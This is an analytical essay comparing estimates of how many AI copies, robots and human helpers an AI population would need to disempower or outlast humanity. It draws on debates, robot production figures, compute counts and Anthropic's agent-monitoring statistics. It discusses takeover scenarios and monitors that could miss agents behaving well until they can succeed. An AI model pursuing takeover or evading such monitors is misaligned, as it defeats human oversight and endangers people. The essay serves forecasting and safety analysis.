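Lee didn't think so. He had just said that a society run by AI, in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, would need tens of millions of people. When Cotra explained that she meant a world that also had millions of robots, he was less definite and said the number might be millions, or tens or hundreds of millions. Neither had calculated a figure, and Cotra said she badly wanted a detailed map of who and what the AI industry depends on.

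Their shared guess about the present gives a rough idea of what each view requires. Suppose 30 million people now do the work that sustains AI, and the amount of work stays the same. If robots did 95% of it, 1.5 million people would still be needed. If they did 99%, 300,000 would be needed. Robots would have to do 99.99% of the work to reduce the number to 3,000.

Lee expects automation to stall at 95 to 99% of a typical job for a long time, because hiring a person for the rest is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. He compared this to Waymo's driverless taxis. Ten years ago their software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Cotra's estimate of thousands depends on robots being able to do the last 1 to 5% of the work in almost every trade at once.

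Lee's strongest reason is that the work left for people is scattered. If the AIs need a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Such jobs can require many people even when they take little time. For example, if the AIs relied on 50,000 sites and each needed one person present day and night, they would need about 210,000 people working 40 hours a week, most of them waiting for something to go wrong. With 1,000 sites, they would need 4,200.

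The number needed depends partly on how small an economy could sustain the AIs. They wouldn't need farms, schools or hospitals, except for any remaining human workers. Clara Collier of Asterisk, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could separate AI's chips and power from the rest of the economy, because they depend on thousands of components whose production few companies have much reason to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, rather than a special machine for each component. She pointed out that language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from the same very broad training.

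### Wear, repair and know-how

Lee also doubts that robots will last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. To keep 10 million robots at work, factories would have to make about 3.3 million a year if each lasted three years, but 520 million a year if each lasted a week. Repairing robots instead of replacing them would greatly reduce the number of new ones needed, but it would require a lot of skilled labor.

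Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quickly. Lee thinks matching the human hand will be much harder than Cotra does, because the hand has so many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force. But he conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. His case therefore depends more on durability than on dexterity.

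His last reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs.

Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because AI chips are so profitable and the chipmaker TSMC can't expand quickly enough to meet demand. She added that more intelligent AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer seems good for chip factories, where the incentive is huge, but weaker for an obscure supplier of valves, whose owner might never pay to have AI learn the trade.

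Cotra also thinks AIs might not need humanoid robots, because superintelligent systems could direct people and machines in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepted that sufficiently clever AI would probably work something out, but thought this could take decades.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

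Her forecast assumes that software and physical work are automated in parallel, and that AI makes large gains in general intelligence. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she argued that once AI had automated AI research, the resulting systems could learn physical skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The main remaining tasks would then be to install AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

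Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He bases this on having seen robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote an article about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. The robots worked well and seemed to need no big breakthrough, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

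### How many doublings

During the debate, Cotra put current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands, and took about 10,000 a year as a starting point. If output doubled every year, it would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it has begun, but said that progress in making robots easy to repair is not.

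*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That starting figure is already out of date. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). At the third quarter's pace, shipments would be more than 64,000 a year.

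| Yearly output at the start | Doublings to reach 1 million a year | Doublings to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, as in the debate | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 16,000, estimate for 2025 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| 64,000, pace in the third quarter of 2026 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 100,000, China's expectation for 2026 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

The last row comes from Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, which reported in November that China expected to make more than 100,000 humanoids during the year. That would require a fourth quarter about four times as large as the third. The Chinese total may include small personal robots that Counterpoint leaves out, since PrimeBOT's robots cost only about $3,000 each. The independent counts also differ. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint's figures imply about 22,000 robots and another research firm's imply about 19,000.

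If output kept doubling every year from its late-2026 pace, factories would be making about 43 million humanoids a year by the beginning of 2036, when Cotra's ten years end. If each lasted three years, about 55 million would be at work. That is more than the millions of bodies she thinks AIs need, so the number of robots alone doesn't rule out her forecast. At the same rate, output would reach 100 million a year in about 2037, well before Lee's median.

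Denain and Rivière estimate that output of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but they call this growth anomalous. It began from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted robots for research or publicity. In 2026 shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth, while factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are therefore some evidence against him, but they don't show how long robots would last in harsher workplaces such as mines.

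### Gears and car factories

Yearly doubling also can't continue without more parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with what a robot needs. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. A simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and factories make about three million of them a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Robot production would reach that limit after three doublings from its late-2026 pace. More dexterous hands could require several times as many reducers per robot.

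They expect suppliers to raise this limit. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take factories with about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant, some 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. So a fleet of the size Cotra had in mind would need a workforce no larger than a small city's, plus the people who make the parts.

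On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman gave a much higher estimate, based on the weight of material that car factories handle. He said the car industry, if converted, could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives the arithmetic. Ninety million cars at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg, and half of that capacity would yield about 840 million robots weighing 80 kg each. Todd thought the conversion might take less than five years. He noted that without the car factories, growth from 10,000 to a billion robots a year would take 17 yearly doublings.

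Weight is a poor guide here, because a robot has many more joints than a car. Building a billion robots a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take six billion reducers a year, 2,000 times current production. In the discussion of Todd's article, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a commenter pointed out that humanoid robots also need computing power and rare earth elements such as neodymium, whose supply new data centres were already straining. Another objection, much like Lee's, concerned Todd's maintenance costs. A car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and would probably need two new engines and three new transmissions, if it could be kept running at all. Todd accepted that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two.

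The larger difference is over who runs the factories. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots, while Shulman assumes that AI supervises every step. In his account, AIs would begin by using billions of human hands, so people would be most useful to AIs shortly before AIs could do without them. He guessed that physical movements make up perhaps 10% of work today, so a rich country could increase its manual labour about tenfold if office workers switched to it and AI coached them through their phones.

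Shulman said that if the converted industry then grew tenfold, to 10 billion robots a year, human workers would no longer be very important for physical tasks. His figure is thousands of times the millions of bodies that Cotra thought would be enough, mainly because he was describing how large a robot economy could become, while she was asking what minimum an AI population would need.

Shulman expected the robot population to double in less than a year, and later within months. Doubling in one year means spreading the cost of each new factory over one year's production instead of ten, which raises the factory cost per robot roughly tenfold. He thought larger scale and the disappearance of skilled wages could save about as much. But Denain and Rivière found that even fast Chinese factory projects take 6 to 9 months, so doubling every few months would require much faster construction than anyone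 manages now.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. Industry expanded more slowly in the Second World War. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation, and building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years. Kokotajlo's timeline therefore depends almost entirely on superintelligence being able to do things that wartime governments couldn't.

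The bank JPMorgan expects much slower growth in the United States, according to Laurente-Ticong in *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035*. It forecasts 300,000 to 400,000 American-made humanoids by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, with output doubling roughly every two and a half years between those dates. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so this forecast covers only a small part of the industry. But JPMorgan lists dexterous hands, training data and factory space among the obstacles, and Chinese companies need these too. In a 2026 survey of organisations in 16 countries, only 3% were expanding their use of humanoid robots across several sites.

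## The estimates in common units, beside present deployment

Cotra and Lee argued about robots and human hands. Other authors counted copies, workers or chips, and some described a condition of society without giving a number. The table lists the main estimates by date. It leaves out Kokotajlo's conquistador example, which suggests that a small force can win but doesn't give its size. It also leaves out the nearly one billion robots in Romeo Dean's slower story, because they defeat a rival country, not humanity.

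| Author and year | Quantity | Figure | Ability and speed assumed | Coordination assumed | Outcome meant | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Dependence on AI | None given | Able to seek influence; no speed given | Many systems fail at about the same time | Society can't recover | Sufficient, if the systems fail together |
| Christiano, 2021 | AI workers | 100 billion | Human level, human speed | Not specified | Loss of control | Sufficient, by a wide margin |
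| Karnofsky, 2022 | Copies | About 300 million at first, growing to roughly 8 billion | Well-paid professional, human speed | AIs everywhere, including those people rely on | Death, enslavement or containment of everyone | Sufficient |
| Cotra, 2022 | Copies doing research | Hundreds of thousands or millions | Able scientist, about 100 times human speed | All copies of one model | Death, enslavement or subjugation of everyone | Sufficient, by assumption |
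| MIRI, 2025 | AI scientists | "A small nation" | Brilliant scientist, 10,000 times human speed | Complete | Defeat of humanity | Sufficient |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Chips running one AI | 200,000 | Far beyond human, 30 times human speed | One shared mind | Destruction of humanity | Depicted |
| *AI 2027*, December 2027 | Copies | 400,000 | Superhuman, 100 times human speed | Almost a single mind | Loss of control | Depicted |
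| *AI 2027*, mid-2030 | Robots | About 32 million, inferred from the story | Superhuman AI in command | Rival AIs working together | Human extinction | Depicted |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Human roles that AI takes over | None given | Cheaper than people at most work | Not needed | Permanent loss of influence | Probably sufficient |
| Amodei, 2026 | "Geniuses" | 50 million | Better than Nobel Prize winners, 10 to 100 times human speed | All or part of the population | World takeover, by force or influence | Sufficient for "a fairly good shot" |
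| Cotra, 2026 | Bodies for physical work | Millions, nearly all robots | Able to run and expand the AI industry | One AI population | AI outlasts humanity | Necessary for that outcome |

No source in the table argues that AI systems would need a minimum number of copies to overpower humanity. The only claim about what is necessary concerns AIs that would have to carry on after people were gone.

### Workers and shares of the workforce

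The next table compares the estimates by multiplying copies by speed. Except in its first row, it treats each copy as no more able than one skilled person. The last column shows how many ordinary people's work each worker would have to do for the whole group to match 8 billion people, which is roughly the AI population that Karnofsky called a civilisation-level problem in his Cold Takes post.

| Estimate | Human-equivalent workers | Share of the 5 billion people of working age | Output per worker needed to match 8 billion people |
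|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, 50,000 coders at 30 times human speed | 1.5 million | 0.03% | 5,300 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 6 million | 0.12% | 1,300 |
| *AI 2027*, December 2027 | 40 million | 0.8% | 200 |
| Amodei, taking 50 million as the total | 50 million | 1% | 160 |
| Cotra, for a million copies | 100 million | 2% | 80 |
| Karnofsky, first population | 300 million | 6% | 27 |
| MIRI, for a nation the size of Iceland | 4 billion | 80% | 2 |
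| Karnofsky, later population | 8 billion | 160% | 1 |
| Christiano, 2021 | 100 billion | 2,000% | 0.08 |

The coders in the first row are OpenBrain's research staff in March 2027, and they do not overpower anyone. The row shows how small a share of the world's workforce could do most of one company's research. The estimate in Amodei's row could be very different, since his figures allow anything from 10 million to 5 billion workers.

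The second table leaves out four rows of the first. Christiano's 2019 post and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe how much people depend on AI or how many human roles it has taken over, and neither measure has a fixed relationship to the number of copies running.

The robots in *AI 2027* and the bodies in Cotra's 2026 estimate do physical work. If each robot in *AI 2027* matched one manual worker, the 32 million robots would equal 0.6% of the working-age population, but the story doesn't give their productivity. The number of robots also doesn't measure how much thinking the AIs behind them can do.

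### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they assume different AI thinking speeds. In copies, they range from 200,000, if each chip in Yudkowsky and Soares's story counts as one copy, to Christiano's 100 billion, a ratio of 500,000. Converting to human-equivalent workers reduces the ratio to about 17,000. The conversion moves MIRI's estimate the most, from near the bottom of the list to near the top, because that estimate assumes an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. A reader who doubts that assumption would place the estimate lower.

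Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from the assumed ability of the AIs. Karnofsky assumes copies about as capable as well-paid people, so his estimate requires billions of them. The last column shows roughly how much more capable the AIs in the other estimates would have to be to match them. For Agent-5, the model in the December 2027 row, each human-equivalent worker would have to achieve as much as 200 ordinary people. That ratio may be far too low for finding flaws in software, where one excellent programmer can succeed after thousands of others have missed something, and far too high for unloading ships. Nobody has estimated such a ratio for war or politics. The column also depends on Karnofsky's intuition that an AI population equal to humanity's is dangerous. If half that population would be enough, every figure in the column halves.

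Karnofsky's scenario requires nearly all AIs to coordinate, whereas Amodei thinks a small fraction might sometimes be enough, so the same world could be over one threshold and under the other. Coordination also determines how much a large group achieves. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argued that running more agents in parallel lets them finish many problems sooner but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he collected, gains on hard problems often shrank very quickly and sometimes seemed to stop.

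Suppose, only as an illustration, that a group's power to solve one hard problem grew with the square root of its size. Christiano's 100 billion workers outnumber Agent-5's 40 million by 2,500 to one, but they would be only 50 times better at inventing a new weapon. They would keep the full 2,500-to-one advantage on jobs that divide easily, such as watching every street in a country. Headcount would then matter more for holding power than for making the inventions that might win it.

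Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems could change the result. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the limit on swarms matters while the underlying models keep improving. He also said people widely credit a large swarm for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. If they are right, parallel agents can sometimes do more on a hard problem than Naam's data suggest.

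The estimate also depends on which outcome is meant. In *AI 2027*, people lose control when Agent-5 is doing as much thinking as 40 million people, but the attack comes two and a half years later. The AI population that Buterin quoted from the same scenario would equal 240 billion people, 6,000 times as many.

The estimates also differ in how much human help they assume. Agent-5 needs few copies partly because officials and generals follow its advice, and the conquistadors had native allies who outnumbered them by at least 80 to one. People can also help unwittingly, for example by continuing to build the robots, and this is the kind of help Cotra and Lee disagreed about. Without any human help, an AI population would need more copies and far more machines.

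### What the world's chips could run

In theory, Karnofsky's first population would already fit on the world's AI chips. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips relative to Nvidia's H100. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Fifteen million could do about 3 × 10^22 a second, enough to run about 300 million copies at the 10^14 FLOP per second that Karnofsky allowed for each.

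But he imagined one developer running all of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, which by the same calculation is 60 to 90 million copies across the three. Chips also run models well below their maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for memory. Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30% of the maximum, which would cut the worldwide figure to between 15 and 90 million copies. If each copy needed Cotra's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second, the figure would be a hundred times lower still.

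Restrepo's labour-share estimate used 10^21 FLOP per second for all the world's computers in early 2023. With the new total of 3 × 10^22 and his lower figure for the brain, computing power would have to double about 8 times, not 13, before AI able to do any job could limit workers to half of national income. Some of the difference between the totals may come from counting low-precision 8-bit operations.

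Because memory matters so much, a chip's arithmetic capacity is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that, across all AI chips sold, total 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Li modelled agents that hold 262,000 tokens of earlier work in memory and add about 1,000 at each request. A Russian article on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that when Epoch AI tested one of Nvidia's newest chips with a real model, the chip did about half the predicted work. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow.

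The newest estimate of how many agents there could be comes from Li and Bye (2026), *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected how much of the special memory used in AI chips will ship from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, so it counts as one copy.

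They found that the chips could run 33 to 171 million copies of today's most capable models. That is 11 to 57% of Karnofsky's 300 million, or 0.7 to 3.4% of the working-age population. Since the copies run through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less compute, and those copies would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. Measured in hours, that would reach Karnofsky's "same ballpark" as humanity within about two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

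This doesn't establish the year in which AI passes Karnofsky's threshold. Li and Bye count hours and leave out quality, which his argument depends on. Many of the chips don't exist yet, and the ones that do won't all run agents. OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing to run models in 2025, according to Denain and colleagues, and the rest went to training and experiments.

There may not be enough paid work either. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the projected computing served customers at today's prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices will probably fall, as a commenter on the article pointed out. Epoch AI has found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Customers would use cheaper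 agents for more work, but it isn't clear how much more.

A deployment threshold concerns the AI systems people use, so idle chips wouldn't count toward most of the estimates. They would count in Karnofsky's scenario of an escaped AI, where a glut of computing would be the hazard he worried about, because the AI could cheaply rent it to run more copies of itself.

### Karnofsky's calculation with current figures

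Karnofsky divided 10^30 FLOP of training compute by an assumed 10^14 FLOP per second for each running copy. The compute used to run GPT-5 suggests a present-day value for the second number. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a software engineer does in an eight-hour day on METR's tasks. A copy keeping pace with the engineer would therefore produce about 28 to 280 tokens per second and use between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A middle case of 100 tokens per second at 300 billion FLOP each gives 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a third of Karnofsky's figure.

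The training figure is harder to update because leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. *AI 2027* puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and describes a fictional company that has a model trained with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025. The table uses 10^27 FLOP as a round guess for the largest recent training runs.

| FLOP used in training | Copies for a year at 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second | At 3 × 10^13 | At 1.7 × 10^14 |
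|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25, for GPT-4 | 210,000 | 21,000 | 3,700 |
| 10^27, a guess for recent models | 11 million | 1.1 million | 190,000 |
| 10^30, Karnofsky's figure for 2036 | 11 billion | 1.1 billion | 190 million |

The current version of his calculation gives about a million copies running for a year, or 0.02% of the working-age population. That is 300 times fewer than his 300 million, because the training run is a thousand times smaller than the one he imagined, while each copy needs about a third as much compute.

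The gap could close fairly quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in each of the past five years, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of models a given set of chips can run. If that continued, and training runs grew 2.6-fold a year like the world's chips, a 300-fold gap would close in a little under three years. The same article gives Tom Davidson's estimate that automated AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, which would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million. But the tripling applies to models of fixed ability, and developers usually use some of the efficiency gains to run larger, more capable models that need more computing power.

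The calculation has also become a worse guide to what companies can run. Karnofsky based it on the computers used for training because he expected training to cost far more than running. Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI was spending about 10^25 FLOP a day on running models in 2025, which adds up to a 10^27 FLOP training run every hundred days. At 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second per copy, that would support almost 4 million copies, well inside their range of 400,000 to 300 million. In an interview excerpt that *Counting AGIs* collected in 2024, Tom Davidson had imagined 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel, which is close to that number.

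The number still measures something different from Karnofsky's. The conversion uses only software tasks with clear instructions, which GPT-5 could do, while Karnofsky assumed a system that could do a whole job without further training. Errors also accumulate over long projects. If an agent gets each day's work right 90% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will finish a 20-day project without a mistake about one time in eight. A system that counts as a human-equivalent worker on hour-long tasks may therefore be of little use on month-long ones.

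### Agents and research inside Anthropic

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The count covers only its most-used internal platform, so the real total is probably higher. Those 30,000 agents are three times the roughly 10,000 people who, by Denain and colleagues' figure, work at all the leading AI laboratories, but only 0.0006% of the world's working-age population. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI in March 2027.

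Anthropic's figure can't be converted into human-equivalent workers because it doesn't include a speed factor or a measure of quality. Several agents may be working on one engineer's request, and some may be doing work that a person would have skipped. Cotra's and Christiano's accounts depend more on what happens if the agents stop obeying, and the monitoring figures are more informative about that than the headcount is.

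An automated monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly 21,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic therefore already depends on machines for nearly all of the checking. The low rate of blocked actions is reassuring about ordinary work but is much weaker evidence about agents that, like Alex, behave well until they have a real chance of success.

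Anthropic also tries to measure the share of research that AI does, the quantity in Cotra's scenario. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads": it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at that level or the one below, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction. None was fully autonomous.

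Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so the company was judging itself. Even taken at face value, 26% is far from what Cotra describes. If that work took no time and the rest still took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times faster. If the whole 90% took no time, research would go ten times faster, about half of the speedup in Cotra's fastest cases. Supervision takes time too, so the real gains must be smaller.

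The index covers AI research at one company, while the copies of Alex worked on every science. But Cotra now thinks AI research is the field to monitor, and the share rose very quickly. Six months is too short a record to extrapolate from, especially because full automation, by Cotra's definition, means working without the supervisors.

### Adoption, dependence and machines

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau survey question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Large organisations have moved faster. In a McKinsey survey cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, 40% of them were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

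None of this measures Christiano's quantity. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it has bought AI licences for three people in marketing or handed its payroll to an AI agent. It loosely indicates how much work AI does, but not how quickly people could take that work back. A country where 22% of firms use AI could be less safe than one where 60% do if the 22% include the power companies.

Counting traffic doesn't solve the problem either. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, the seven-day average of token use in August was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from rereading text, so it's hard to tell from the total how much work they did or who needed it.

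A survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos comes closer. One in five of 1,106 employed Americans reported that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Spare workers eventually disappear as work moves from people to machines in this way. For now, most of those colleagues and contractors presumably still know how to do the work, and the survey didn't ask how long it would take to hand it back.

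The physical quantities are much further from the estimates. Companies shipped about 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, about 1/840 of the number in the estimate for *AI 2027*'s attack. But humanoids are only a small part of the machinery that software controls. Drones, factory arms and power grids matter more to whether people could recover, though the number of machines is a poor guide to that too.

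Failures are better evidence of dependence than surveys. Most services recovered within days of CrowdStrike's faulty update. A comparable figure for AI would be how long a bank or a power company would take to resume its work after its AI agents stopped.
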